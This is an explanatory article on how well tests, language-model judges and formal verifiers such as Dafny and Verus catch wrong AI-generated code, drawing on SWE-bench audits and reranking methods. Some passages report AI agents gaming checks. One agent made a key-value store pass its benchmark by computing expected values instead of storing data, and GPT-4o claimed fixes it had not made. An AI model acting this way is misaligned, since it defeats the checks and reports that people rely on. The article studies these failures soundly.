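# How reliable are AI models at checking generated code against formal specifications?

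## What does it mean to check generated code, and against what?

Program verification is the study of how to show that a program does what it should. For most of the field's history, which began in the 1960s, people wrote the programs being verified. Many programs now come from large language models, which generate text, including code, and can produce a different output each time they run. A developer can easily ask one model for a hundred versions of the same function. Each program a model produces for a given task is a *candidate*. Some candidates will be right and others wrong, often differing by only a character or two, so the developer needs a way to tell them apart. The developer can run tests, prove a theorem about the code, or ask a language model for a verdict, perhaps the same model that wrote the candidates.

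How far such a verdict deserves trust depends on what counts as right, and programmers use three different standards.

### Intent, tests and contracts

A *specification* here is any statement of what a program must do. It is informal if written in prose and formal if written in logic or another notation that a machine can check. Users usually describe what they want in a sentence or two of prose, which leaves gaps. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program that keeps one copy of each number returns [1, 2, 3, 4], while a program that drops every repeated number returns [1, 3, 4]. Both fit the request, and only the user can say which is right. Lahiri argues that the user is always the only authority on whether a specification is correct.

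A test suite replaces the prose with a finite list of inputs and expected outputs. HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks from OpenAI, pairs a prose description with a handful of tests for each task. One task is duplicate removal, which has three tests: an empty list, a list without repeats, and [1, 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, 5], which should become [1, 4, 5]. The last test resolves Lahiri's ambiguity, but only for that input, and a program could still be wrong on any list outside the suite.

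A *contract* is a formal specification of one function. It has a precondition, which describes the inputs that the function must handle, and a postcondition, which relates the output to the input. The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, gives the example of a function that takes two integers, x and y, and returns x + y as "more" and x − y as "less". Its postcondition is less < x < more. Dafny rejects this function because the postcondition is false when y is zero or negative. Once the programmer adds the precondition 0 < y, Dafny accepts the same code. Whoever writes the function can then assume that y is positive, because the caller must ensure it. The contract does not restrict what the function does on inputs that violate the precondition.

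### The Hoare triple

The standard way to write down the claim that a program meets a contract goes back to Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). Hoare wrote it P {Q} R, with the program in the middle. Modern authors move the braces and write

{P} C {Q}

where P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition. In words: if P is true before C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, spell it out over inputs and outputs, which comes to this:

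for every input I, if P(I) holds and C terminates on I with output O, then Q(I, O) holds.

The words "for every input" separate a contract from a test suite. A test run establishes the inner statement for one value of I.

A Hoare triple covers only runs in which C finishes, so a program that never finishes can still satisfy it. Hoare's example is a program that divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y, counting the subtractions in q and leaving the remainder in r. Assuming only that the variables are non-negative integers, Hoare proves that at the end x = r + y × q and r is less than y. If y is 0, the loop subtracts zero for ever, but the triple is still true because there is no output on which the postcondition could fail. Hoare therefore described the result as necessary for correctness but not sufficient. Computer scientists call what the triple expresses *partial correctness*, and use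 *total correctness* when termination is also guaranteed. Dafny also proves termination, except in loops that the programmer has specially marked.

### A running example: the largest element of a list

Take the task of returning the largest element of a non-empty list of integers. The precondition is that the list has at least one element. It has to be there, as *Loop invariants* (2012) points out, because only a non-empty array has a maximum. The postcondition has two clauses: the result is in the list, and no element of the list exceeds the result. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, print this contract in the notation of Verus, a proof tool for programs in the language Rust. For a list a and a result r, with i ranging over the positions in the list, it amounts to

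P: length(a) > 0

Q: (for all i, a[i] ≤ r) and (for some i, a[i] = r)

Neither clause is enough alone. A program that always returns the first element satisfies the membership clause, and one that returns the largest element plus one satisfies the clause that nothing in the list exceeds the result. Together they allow exactly one answer. Suppose r and s both satisfy Q. Since r is in the list and nothing in the list exceeds s, r ≤ s. By the same argument s ≤ r, so r = s.

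Now consider a faulty candidate, here in Python:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

On [5, 3, 7] the running maximum goes from 0 to 5, stays at 5, and ends at 7, which is correct. On [-3, -1] neither number is greater than 0, so the function returns 0, which is not in the list. The right answer is -1. In general the program returns the larger of 0 and the true maximum, so it is wrong exactly when every number in the list is negative. Starting from the first element of the list instead of from 0 fixes the error.

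### Three kinds of checker, two kinds of error

A checker makes a *false acceptance* when it accepts a wrong program and a *false rejection* when it rejects a correct one. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong programs that the checker accepts, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct programs that it rejects. When there are a hundred candidates to choose from, rejecting a few correct ones does little harm as long as the checker accepts another correct one, but a single false acceptance can put a bug into the finished product.

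Whether a result counts as either error depends on the standard. Accepting code that satisfies its contract is correct by that standard, but it can still be a false acceptance if the code doesn't do what the user intended. Much of the confusion about how well a method works comes from not stating which standard is being used.

**Running tests.** To catch the faulty program, a test suite needs a list with only negative numbers and the correct expected output. Ordinary suites may well lack such a list. The software company MacPaw has translated the HumanEval task into Swift with two tests, one using the list [1, 2, 3] and the other a list of eleven numbers whose largest is 124. The faulty program passes both, even though the longer list contains three negative numbers. Random inputs can easily miss the fault too. If each number has an even chance of being negative, a list of ten is all negative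 only about once in a thousand draws. False acceptance is therefore the typical error of testing. In an extreme case from Wilf and colleagues, a program that should recognise prime numbers is tested only on the input 3, so code that merely compares its input with 3 passes. False rejections also occur when a test has the wrong expected output or requires something the user never asked for.

A contract can also help test code. Lahiri describes contracts written as executable assertions, which a computer evaluates each time the function runs. If the membership clause were written as an assertion, it would fail when the function was called on [-3, -1]. Somebody would still have to call the function on that input, but they would not need to work out beforehand that the answer should be -1.

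**Asking a model.** A *model-based verifier* is a language model or a trained scorer that judges whether a program is correct without proving it. It needs neither an input that exposes the bug nor a contract. To catch the faulty program, it has to notice that starting the running maximum at 0 gives the wrong answer when every number is negative. A careful human reviewer has to notice the same thing, and can also miss it.

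The method does not rule out either error. PANOPTES's *calib·HumanEval/35* gives a small example of the second. It records two older language models grading HumanEval's own reference solution to the largest-element task. That solution starts from the first element and is correct by the contract above. Claude Sonnet gave it 0.8 out of 1 and GPT-4o gave it 0.5, both because it crashes on an empty list. A selection rule that required a mean score of 0.7 would have rejected this correct program. Whether the complaint is fair depends on the standard. The prose description asks for the maximum element of "the list" and leaves the empty case open, while the precondition excludes it. The faulty program returns 0 on an empty list, so the criticism both models made of the correct program does not apply to it.

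A *formal verifier*, such as Dafny or Verus, is a program that accepts code only after checking a proof that the code meets a stated contract. It needs both clauses of the contract to catch the faulty program. With both, no proof exists, because [-3, -1] is a counterexample to the membership clause. The verifier will therefore reject the code even if nobody thought of negative numbers. If the contract has only the clause that no element exceeds the result, the faulty program provably meets it.

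People do write the weaker contract. A University of Utah teaching file in Dafny specifies its maximum function with only that clause. The code in the file is correct, but the faulty version would also satisfy the contract. Wang and colleagues found a similar omission in a contract for a function that returns a shortest list from a collection of lists. The contract fixed the length of the result but did not require the result to belong to the collection, so for {[1, 2], [3]} it permits the answer [9].

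A formal verifier should never accept code that violates the specification it is given, provided, Wilf and colleagues add, that the software the check relies on is sound. But it will reject some correct code. Wilf and colleagues cite a 1953 theorem by Henry Gordon Rice, by which no general-purpose analysis of programs in an ordinary programming language can accept all the correct ones and none of the wrong ones. According to Dafny's guide, an error can therefore mean either that the code and the specification disagree or that they agree but the tool cannot find the proof, and it can be difficult to tell which.

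### Two meanings of "verifier"

Researchers on language models and researchers on program proof both use the word "verifier", but for things with very different guarantees. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), a verifier is either a reward model, which is trained to score answers, or a language model prompted to judge them, and it outputs a number. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, a review of evidence on how to spend computing power, applies the word to any component that judges candidates. For Wilf and for Wang and their colleagues, the verifier is Verus, which accepts code only if a proof succeeds. "Verified code" can therefore mean code that a model rated highly or code that comes with a theorem. The qualifiers "model-based" and "formal" distinguish the two.

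"Sound" and "complete" are also used inconsistently. Wilf and colleagues call a verifier "sound" if it makes no false acceptances and "complete" if it makes no false rejections. Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it does not reject valid behaviour, while Wang and colleagues call nearly the same property "complete". "False acceptance" and "false rejection" are safer terms because nobody has swapped their meanings.

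### Choosing one candidate from many

In *best-of-n sampling*, a system generates n candidates and uses a selection rule to choose which one to return. The rule may pick the candidate with the highest score from a model-based verifier, any candidate that passes a set of tests, or the first one that a formal verifier accepts. Emadi distinguishes a checker, which accepts or rejects candidates one at a time, from a selector, which only has to pick one out of several. A selector's scores can be badly off in absolute terms, as long as a correct candidate scores highest.

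Two things must happen for the user to receive a correct program: the model has to produce one, and the rule has to pick it. *Coverage*, which many papers write as pass@k, measures the first. It is the probability that at least one of k candidates is correct. If each candidate is correct with probability p, independently of the rest, then

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2, five candidates give a coverage of about 67%. Experimenters usually estimate coverage from a larger batch of n candidates. If c of them are correct, the chance that a random subset of k contains at least one correct candidate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

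The simple formula applies to one task at a time, and using an average p across tasks badly overstates coverage. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, has an average success rate of 27% on problems from the MATH benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Coverage calculated from each problem's measured success rate is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

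The *selection gap* is coverage minus the share of tasks on which the returned candidate is correct. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* calls the same quantity the generation-verification gap. With enough samples, the small Llama model produces at least one correct answer on 98% of MATH problems, but a majority vote, which returns the most common answer, is correct on only about 43%, a gap of about 55 percentage points. Majority voting suits mathematics problems because identical answers are easy to count. Two correct programs seldom match character for character, so selecting among programs requires some other rule.

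Experimenters generally measure the selection gap for code by grading the chosen program with *hidden tests*, which the generator and selection rule never see. *Verification Trap* (2026), for example, draws 64 candidates per task and takes the share of tasks where at least one candidate passes the hidden tests, minus the share where the selected candidate does. Like any test suite, hidden tests can miss bugs. Suppose a model writes four candidates for the largest-element task, one correct and three that start from 0, and a rule picks among them at random. Under the contract, coverage on this task is 100%, but the user gets a correct program a quarter of the time. If the hidden tests are the two in MacPaw's suite, all four candidates pass, and the measured selection gap is zero.

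## How much does passing the tests establish?

Passing a test suite shows that a program gave the expected output on the inputs in the suite. Its behavior on every other input has to be inferred. A tester could run the faulty largest-element function on a million lists that each contain a positive number and learn nothing about the all-negative lists where it fails.

A tester who picks inputs at random can at least calculate the chance of missing a fault. If a program fails on a fraction f of the inputs that the tester draws from, it passes m independent random tests with probability

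(1 − f)^m

For the random ten-number lists described earlier, f is 1/1,024, so the faulty function passes a hundred random tests about 91% of the time. Finding the fault may take thousands of tests unless the tester thinks to try negative numbers, in which case one is enough. For the very low failure rates that safety-critical software must meet, the number of tests needed, m, becomes impractically large.

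### More tests for the same programs

Researchers first graded generated code with small test suites. HumanEval has 164 tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each, according to *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025). *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a framework that enlarges such suites automatically. A language model proposes new inputs, a mutation procedure generates many more by altering existing ones, and a reference solution supplies the expected outputs. The enlarged version of HumanEval, called HumanEval+, has about 80 times as many tests.

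The extra tests exposed wrong programs that the original suite had accepted. Pass@k fell by an average of 13.6 to 15.3 percent, according to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023). EvalPlus's developers later used the same method to extend MBPP, a set of Python tasks for beginners with only a few tests each. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes the result, MBPP+, as a stricter check on edge cases.

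EvalPlus's developers also cut HumanEval+ by a factor of 47 and found the smaller suite about as effective. It is less than twice the size of the original HumanEval suite, so most of the improvement must have come from better inputs rather than more of them.

### Patches that passed and were wrong

SWE-bench, which largely replaced HumanEval as the standard measure, uses real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the project's code and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The grader then runs tests that failed before the human developers' fix and passed after it, along with tests that should pass both before and after. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen the tasks and published a subset of 500, SWE-bench Verified.

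*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines patches from three tools that had solved between 53% and 62% of those 500 tasks, according to the benchmark's grader. The grader runs only the test files that the human developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers also ran each project's other test files, 7.8% of the passing patches failed a test that the human fix passed.

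Running every developer test still left errors undetected. Wang, Pradel and Liu therefore built PatchDiff, which has a language model compare a generated patch with the human one and write tests that pass under one and fail under the other. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. Such a difference isn't necessarily an error, because the reports leave many details open. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51. Half of the 22 wrong patches had passed every developer test. They estimate from this sample that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, and that this had inflated the tools' scores by a little over six percentage points. They counted none of the undecided patches as wrong, so the true share could be well above 11%.

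Project maintainers apply a broader standard than test suites do. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, paid four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a model or a person had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68%. After METR scaled the models' results to allow for this strictness, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, and the models' scores were about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under automated grading.

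That difference includes some patches that failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but also others that maintainers turned down for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. It therefore doesn't measure how often the tests accept faulty code. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025), a study of 18 tasks, likewise found that agents often wrote functionally correct code that nobody could use without changes. The models in the 2026 study also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a reviewer's comments.

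In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because they increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It had also found that many of the tests reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. Because the audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, it was much more likely to find tests that reject correct code than tests that accept incorrect code. It doesn't contradict Wang, Pradel and Liu, who looked only at patches that passed.

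The evidence of contamination, or exposure to the tasks in training, came from questioning the models. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce from memory the human fix for some tasks, or details of the task text. A recalled patch may well be correct, but it is poor evidence of how the model would handle a new bug.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The reviewers did look for tests that let incomplete fixes through. Human engineers judged such tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. In a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, the figure was 4.1%.

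### When a fix comes without a test

Every SWE-bench task includes at least one test that fails until somebody fixes the bug, but in ordinary development there may be no such test. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied that situation using 212 commits (recorded changes to a project's code) from eight open-source projects written mainly in C. Of these, 187 fixed bugs and 25 added small features. For each commit, they gave a model the old source file and the human developer's description of the change, then replaced the developer's version of the function with the model's. They compiled the code, ran the project's test suite where one was available, and had two doctoral students independently inspect every patch. The students traced the code on inputs that triggered the original bug, and agreed on all the patches.

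The models passed between 72% and 87% of the suites that the researchers could run, but the inspectors judged far fewer patches correct. In FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing audio and video, GPT-4o passed all 56 suites, yet the inspectors found only 10 of its 75 FFmpeg patches correct. Even if all 10 were among the 56, at least 46 of the passing patches were wrong. The same subtraction for each project, added up, gives a minimum for each model:

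| Model | Test suites run | Suites passed | Passing patches that were wrong (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 143 | 124 | 69 |
| Ministral3 (14 billion parameters) | 117 | 84 | 54 |
| Qwen3-Coder (30 billion parameters) | 98 | 77 | 34 |

For GPT-4o, 60 of the 69 come from FFmpeg and wolfSSL, an encryption library. Chong and colleagues explain that developers often commit a fix without adding a test for it, so the test suite checks only that older features still work. A patch that leaves the buggy code unchanged therefore passes. GPT-4o returned the code unchanged for 15 of the 212 commits, and at least one of those responses included a confident claim that the bug was fixed.

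The study is a poor guide to how often current models write wrong patches, because its models were weak by late 2026 standards and each had a single attempt. Its findings about the test suites don't depend on the model, because a suite that lacks a test for the bug would accept the same wrong patch from anyone. That probably explains most of the difference between the 11% that Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated and the 56% or more for GPT-4o here.

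### Which errors get through

**Boundary inputs.** Some programs work on ordinary inputs but fail on boundary ones. One SWE-bench task concerned OPTICS, a clustering method in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, which crashed when the user set its minimum sample size to a fraction between 0 and 1. A generated patch passed the tests but still failed for some of those fractions. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data store that nobody has tested with a 4-megabyte value. In both cases the requirement is clear but the test suite lacks the right input, so one more test would catch the error if someone thought to write it.

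A patch can pass every test and still violate a requirement that no test covers. Half of the 22 wrong patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu identified fixed the reported problem but broke something else. One was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra, which requires the points of a plane to have real coordinates. When a setting called "evaluate" was off, SymPy reported an error about imaginary coordinates even when both coordinates were real. The human developers corrected the check. The generated patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which removed the false error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. The patch passed because no test in the benchmark's suite tried to create such a point with the setting off.

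**Programs fitted to the visible tests.** The errors above can happen by accident, but a coding agent that repeatedly revises a program until it scores well can also arrive at code that works only under test conditions. *The Time Is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) first reported one such case, which Krentsel and colleagues analyse in their later paper. The researchers asked an agent to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version had six times the throughput and passed every correctness test, but it had stopped storing the data. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, and the new code calculated the expected value whenever the benchmark requested one, according to *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026), which recounts a talk by Ion Stoica,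 one of the researchers.

Krentsel and colleagues attribute this to two separate omissions. They admit they had not thought to write down the requirement that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. The benchmark also used predictable values, whereas real users store arbitrary ones. Less predictable test data would have made this particular shortcut fail, but the requirement would still have been missing.

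*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes withholding the material used to check a program from the agent that writes it, so that the agent cannot tailor the program to the checks. Hiding the tests would stop an agent from copying expected answers out of a test file. It would have helped less with the key-value store if the hidden tests had used the same predictable values as the benchmark the agent was trying to speed up. Hidden tests also protect less when a developer keeps generating programs until one passes, since each new program is another chance for a wrong one to pass.

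### Property-based tests and fuzzing

The standard way to test more inputs is to have a computer generate them. In *property-based testing*, the programmer writes a property that should hold for every input, and a library such as QuickCheck generates many inputs and looks for one that violates it. For the largest-element task, the property can be the two clauses of the contract. *Fuzzing* feeds a program many generated or altered inputs and, in its simplest form, only watches for crashes. That requires no expected outputs, but it would not catch a program that wrongly returns 0 for [-3, -1] unless somebody also supplied a property or a reference solution to check the output against.

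The gain can be large. A computer can test ten thousand random ten-number lists very quickly, and the faulty function has only about a 6 in 100,000 chance of passing them all. But the result depends heavily on how the generator chooses its inputs. With thirty numbers per list, only about one list in a billion is all negative, so ten thousand tests would almost certainly miss the fault. A generator that also produces one-number lists would expose it within a few draws.

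For the key-value store, a suitable property is that reading a name returns the last value saved under it. If the tests use long random values, the agent's shortcut would almost certainly fail. But to write this property, the programmer has to state the requirement that the researchers left out. A store could also pass every test of this property and still lose its data in a power cut, unless the tests include one.

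Generated tests have had mixed results on real projects. Wang, Pradel and Liu tried two existing test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 passing SWE-bench patches. Neither found any differences from the human fix, while PatchDiff found differences for 56 patches. The comparison somewhat overstates PatchDiff's advantage, because technical problems limited Pynguin to producing tests for only 3 of the patches and CoverUp for only 40. PatchDiff also needs the human fix to compare against, which a benchmark auditor has but a developer waiting for a bug to be fixed does not.

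Naming a technique in the prompt does little to make a coding agent use it well. In September 2026, Luu's *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* reported an experiment in which agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol implemented Zstd, a data-compression format. Luu tried 26 prompts, most of which told the agent to use a particular technique or tool, and ran each one 80 times at each of two effort levels. The score was the share of runs that passed every hidden test. No technique did dramatically better than the rest, and agents with no extra instructions scored well above average. At the higher effort level, prompts about fuzzing and property-based testing did slightly better on average than those about formal methods. At the lower level, the results were more mixed.

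Luu read the agents' work and found that they mostly used the techniques superficially. Of the 160 runs that used QuickCheck, Luu counted 63 that checked only one property. Agents also tended to test with completely random data, which a Zstd decoder rejects almost at once, so the tests seldom reached the code where bugs were likely. Their hand-written tests had similar weaknesses. For example, one Zstd feature splits data into four streams, and agents often tested it with four identical streams, which cannot reveal whether a program puts the streams in the wrong order. Agents told to write their tests before the code wrote twice as many tests as agents given no extra instructions, but their results were worse.

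## How do models score and rank candidate programs?

Most selection rules give every candidate a score and return the one with the highest. *Reranking* means ordering candidates by a score that a system computes after generating them. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026), which deals with code for designing computer chips, defines the problem as

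chosen program = the candidate y with the largest R(x, y)

where x is the task description and R is the scoring function. R can use the probability of the program's text, the results of running it, a language model's opinion of it, or some combination.

Researchers developed most of these scores in 2022 and 2023, for short programs written by models that are now obsolete. The gains they measured are out of date, but newer systems still use many of the same formulas.

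### Scores from the model that wrote the code

In *self-ranking*, the model that wrote the candidates also scores them. The cheapest score comes from the generation process itself. A language model writes a program one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for each possible next token. For a program with L tokens, t1 to tL, the *mean token log-probability* is

(1/L) × [log P(t1 | x) + log P(t2 | x, t1) + … + log P(tL | x, t1, …, tL−1)]

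Without the division by L, the score favours short programs. A 20-token program whose tokens each have probability 0.90 has a total probability of about 12%, while a 40-token program whose tokens each have probability 0.92 has a total of about 4%. The mean ranks the longer program first because its tokens have a higher probability.

A high score shows that the text is typical of what the model writes for such a task, but typical code can be wrong. Starting a running maximum at 0 is common in Python, so the faulty largest-element function could easily score well.

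The measured benefit of this ranking varies by benchmark. Ni, Iyer and colleagues (2023), in *LEVER*, tested a version of it on Codex, an early OpenAI code model, by discarding candidates that crashed and returning the most probable of the rest. The baseline was a single program that Codex wrote by taking the most probable token at every step. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Codex solved by writing Python, ranking raised accuracy from 67.2% to 72.6%. On MBPP, a set of beginners' programming tasks, it lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 60.2%.

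A second approach is to ask the model directly. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a score called P(True). The system shows the model a task and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and uses the probability of the token for "true" as the score. This could help if a model can detect mistakes it made when writing. Ni and colleagues tried a similar method, giving Codex a few examples and having it check its own programs. This method did worse than their simple probability ranking, though that result is weak evidence of how well current models judge code.

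*Coder-Reviewer*, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, multiplies two probabilities:

score = P(program | task) × P(task | program)

The first factor is the probability that the model generates the program from the task description. The second is the probability that the model assigns to the original task description when given the program. For example, a program that returns the first element of a list might be fairly probable for many list tasks, but a description that asks for the largest element is unlikely to follow it, so the second factor lowers the program's score.

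Researchers implement this score in different ways. *DOCE* (2024) normalises the whole product by the length of the program. *Explain-then-Translate* (2023) divides each log-probability by the length of its own text and takes a weighted average. If the task's weight is zero, that average is the mean token log-probability. For the first factor, *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation* (2025) adds up the log-probabilities of the program's tokens without dividing by length. Two papers that report results for "Coder-Reviewer" may therefore rank the same candidates differently.

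On MBPP, Ni and colleagues report 66.9% for the reviewer method, compared with 62.0% for a single program from Codex. But the second factor offers little protection against the largest-element bug, because the faulty function looks like an attempt to find the largest element, so the task description would still be quite probable after it.

The last form of self-ranking is *pairwise comparison*. The model sees two candidates side by side and picks the better one, and the system returns the candidate with the most wins. Seeing both can expose a small difference, such as one function starting from 0 and the other from the first element. Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 questions, which is 6 for four candidates but 2,016 for 64. A knockout tournament needs only n − 1, but one wrong answer can eliminate the only correct program. The order of the two candidates can also affect the model's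 choice, so a well-designed system presents each pair in both orders.

### Scorers trained on right and wrong programs

Instead of relying on what a model already knows about correctness, researchers can train a separate model to predict it. Inala, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, built a scorer called CodeRanker this way. They sampled 100 programs for each training task, ran them on the task's tests, and labelled each program with the result. They then trained CodeBERT, a small model for analysing code, to predict the label from the task and program alone. The score is

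P(correct | task, program)

Training the scorer requires running code, but scoring a new program does not, which helps when that program is unfinished or unsafe to run. Inala and colleagues also trained versions that predict how a program fails, for example by using an undefined variable or returning a value of the wrong type. These versions did better than a scorer trained only on the labels "correct" and "wrong".

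On validation tasks from APPS, a collection of programming problems, CodeRanker raised Codex's accuracy from 26% to 39.6%. The researchers had chosen tasks that Codex solved at least once in 100 attempts, so coverage was 100% and the selection gap was still 60.4 percentage points. On the harder test set, accuracy rose only from 3.8% to 4.5%, while coverage with 100 samples was about 24%.

By a rough calculation, nearly half the validation gain came from avoiding programs that crash. The share of chosen programs that ran without an error rose from 69.7% to 87.0%. If programs that ran had been correct only as often as before, this rise alone would have brought accuracy to about 32%.

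LEVER, the method that Ni and colleagues proposed, does run the candidates. Its trained scorer reads the task, the program and the program's output, which can reveal a mistake that is hard to see in the code. An answer of −5 to "how many students" is suspicious even to someone who hasn't read the program. LEVER multiplies the scorer's estimate by the generation probability:

P(program | task) × P(correct | task, program, output)

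It then adds up this product over all candidates that give the same output, even if their code differs, and returns a program from the group with the highest total.

Ranking Codex's programs with LEVER instead of by probability raised accuracy from 72.6% to 84.5% on GSM8K, from 60.2% to 68.9% on MBPP, and from 77.3% to 81.9% on Spider, a set of database questions. LEVER's verifiers were much smaller than Codex, so a verifier doesn't have to be as capable as the generator to improve its results.

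### Agreement among candidates

Some methods score a candidate by how many others behave the same way. The reasoning is that correct programs must all give the same answers, while wrong programs can fail in many ways.

AlphaCode, which DeepMind built in 2022 for programming competitions, sampled a very large number of programs for each problem. It first discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement. A separate model then wrote new inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave identical outputs on them. These inputs needed no expected outputs, because the system only compared the programs' outputs. It then submitted one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in total.

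MBR-Exec, by Shi and colleagues, also from 2022, returns one program. For each candidate it counts

the number of other candidates whose outputs differ on at least one input

and returns the candidate with the lowest count. This amounts to choosing from the largest group. Ni and colleagues list its accuracy on MBPP as 63.0%, below the 66.9% for reviewer ranking and 68.9% for LEVER.

CodeT, which Chen and colleagues proposed in the same year, also has the model write tests with expected outputs. Both the programs and the tests may be wrong, so CodeT looks for agreement between them. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and gives each group the score

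number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass

A large group that passes few tests can score as highly as a small group that passes many.

Agreement between candidate programs can help rank them even without running them. *Lightweight reranking for language model generations* (2023) scores a candidate by how much of its wording it shares with the others, weighted by the model's confidence. On HumanEval, this was about three percentage points more accurate than ranking by mean token log-probability for each of four models. With the best of them, a version of Codex, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 63.3%.

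### Ranking four candidates by hand

Suppose a model writes four programs for the largest-element task. Program A is the faulty function that starts from 0. Program B adds 0 to the list and returns the maximum, which is the same mistake in different code. Program C starts from the first element and is correct. Program D sorts the list in ascending order and returns the first element, which is the smallest. The probabilities below are invented and much larger than real ones to keep the arithmetic simple.

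| Program | P(program given task) | P(task given program) | Trained scorer's P(correct) | Outputs on [1, 2, 3], [5, 3, 7] and [-3, -1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 3, 7, 0 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3, 7, 0 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 3, 7, -1 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1, 3, -3 |

Ranking by generation probability alone selects A, which is wrong. Coder-Reviewer multiplies the first two columns, giving 0.060 for A, 0.045 for B, 0.075 for C and 0.005 for D, so it selects C.

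LEVER multiplies the first column by the third, which gives 0.120 for A and 0.045 for B. Because A and B have the same outputs, LEVER adds their products, for a total of 0.165. C wins with 0.225. If the scorer had missed the bug and given A and B 0.60 each, their products would be 0.180 and 0.090. C would still have the highest single product, but A and B would win with a total of 0.270.

MBR-Exec picks A or B because they agree with each other and no other program agrees with C. A, B and C would form one group if the system ran the programs on only the first two inputs, and a random choice from that group would be correct a third of the time.

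Suppose that, under CodeT, the model turns the three inputs into tests with the correct expected outputs, 3, 7 and -1. A and B pass the same two tests, so their group scores 4 (two programs × two tests). C passes all three tests but is alone in its group, so it scores 3 and ranks below them. Counting passed tests would have picked C. With two more correct tests on all-negative lists, C's score rises to 5 and it ranks first. If the model makes the same mistake in its tests as in its code, and expects 0 for [-3, -1], A and B score 6 (two programs × three tests) and C scores 2.

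### Scorers for agents that repair software

Recent work on ranking has moved from short functions to coding agents, which fix bugs in whole projects. An agent reads and edits files, runs commands, and produces a patch and a *trajectory*, the record of its reasoning, its actions and their results. Verifiers can score either or both. The main benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, so errors in its tests affect every figure below. Most of the agents use open models that were well behind the best available by late 2026.

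Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, compared two verifiers on 26 attempts at each task. The first verifier runs code. A trained testing agent writes tests for the bug, and the system also runs the project's existing tests to see whether a patch has broken anything. A patch's score is the number of new tests it passes, or zero if another candidate passes more of the existing tests. The second verifier is a model with 14 billion parameters that reads the task, trajectory and patch and answers yes or no to whether the patch is correct. Its score is

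P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

This is close to P(True), except that the researchers trained the model on successful and failed trajectories.

A single attempt solved 34.4% of tasks on average. Using the generated tests to choose among candidate patches raised this to 43.7%, and using the model to choose raised it to 42.8%. The two methods had different weaknesses. For most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the tests separated the best correct patches from the best wrong ones, which led to ties. A few tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

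The model gives finer scores, but Jain and colleagues found signs that it relied on the agent's descriptions of its own work. In one failed attempt, the passages the model attended to most included the agent's claims that it had handled edge cases and that the fix worked. When they trained a verifier on patches alone, without the agent's trajectories, accuracy after selection fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. That drop doesn't show how much the agent's claims mattered, because trajectories also contain useful evidence such as command output.

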